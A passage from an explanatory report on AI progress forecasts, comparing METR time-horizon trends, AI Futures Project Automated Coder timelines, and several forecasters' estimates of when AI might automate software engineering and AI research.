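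None of this had visibly slowed progress by the time METR finished its work. The effect of a slowdown on horizons would depend on its form. A six-month pause would delay every date by six months. Halving the rate of progress would double the remaining wait. If horizons would otherwise double every 4.3 months, agents would reach a month-long horizon about nine months later and a year-long one two years later.

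### Forecasts that are still open

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In the next update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved.

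The original model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need. The forecast therefore depends most on the horizon at which a company could do without its engineers. If the best horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it would reach about 900 hours, or five months of work, in mid-2028. But if engineers are still needed because they know their company's systems, even a horizon of several years on METR's tests might not be enough. Kwa has also built a version of the model with only eight parameters, which METR describes as a forecast of when AI will automate AI development. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which one affects the forecast most, but the model still has to assume how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out.

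Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects a much earlier date. He extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on how much of its research AI does, and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection depends most on the remaining work being no harder to automate than the work Claude already does, but the quarter of the work that Claude did by August was presumably the easiest. Choosing ideas, which OpenAI's researchers think they still do better than AI, may be among the last parts to be automated. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

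METR's study sharply changed some forecasters' views. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance of AI companies building superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both forecasts depend on the speed-up being real and on AI being its main cause, and most of the evidence that AI is the main cause is in the part that Anthropic redacted.

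Naam expects slower progress than those who forecast that agents will do tasks worth years of human work by 2027. OpenAI's internal figures imply an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026, doubling every 19 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month in about 2041. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would instead start at 44 minutes and double every six months, reaching a month in September 2030. The slower view therefore depends heavily on why agents fail at short tasks, which OpenAI has not published.

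Dwarkesh Patel's objection, that models can't learn on the job as people do, doesn't depend on the growth rate. If the problem lasts into the 2030s, as he expected, agents could reach a time horizon of more than a year on METR's tests before 2030 and still be unable to take over the job of someone who has spent a year in one factory.
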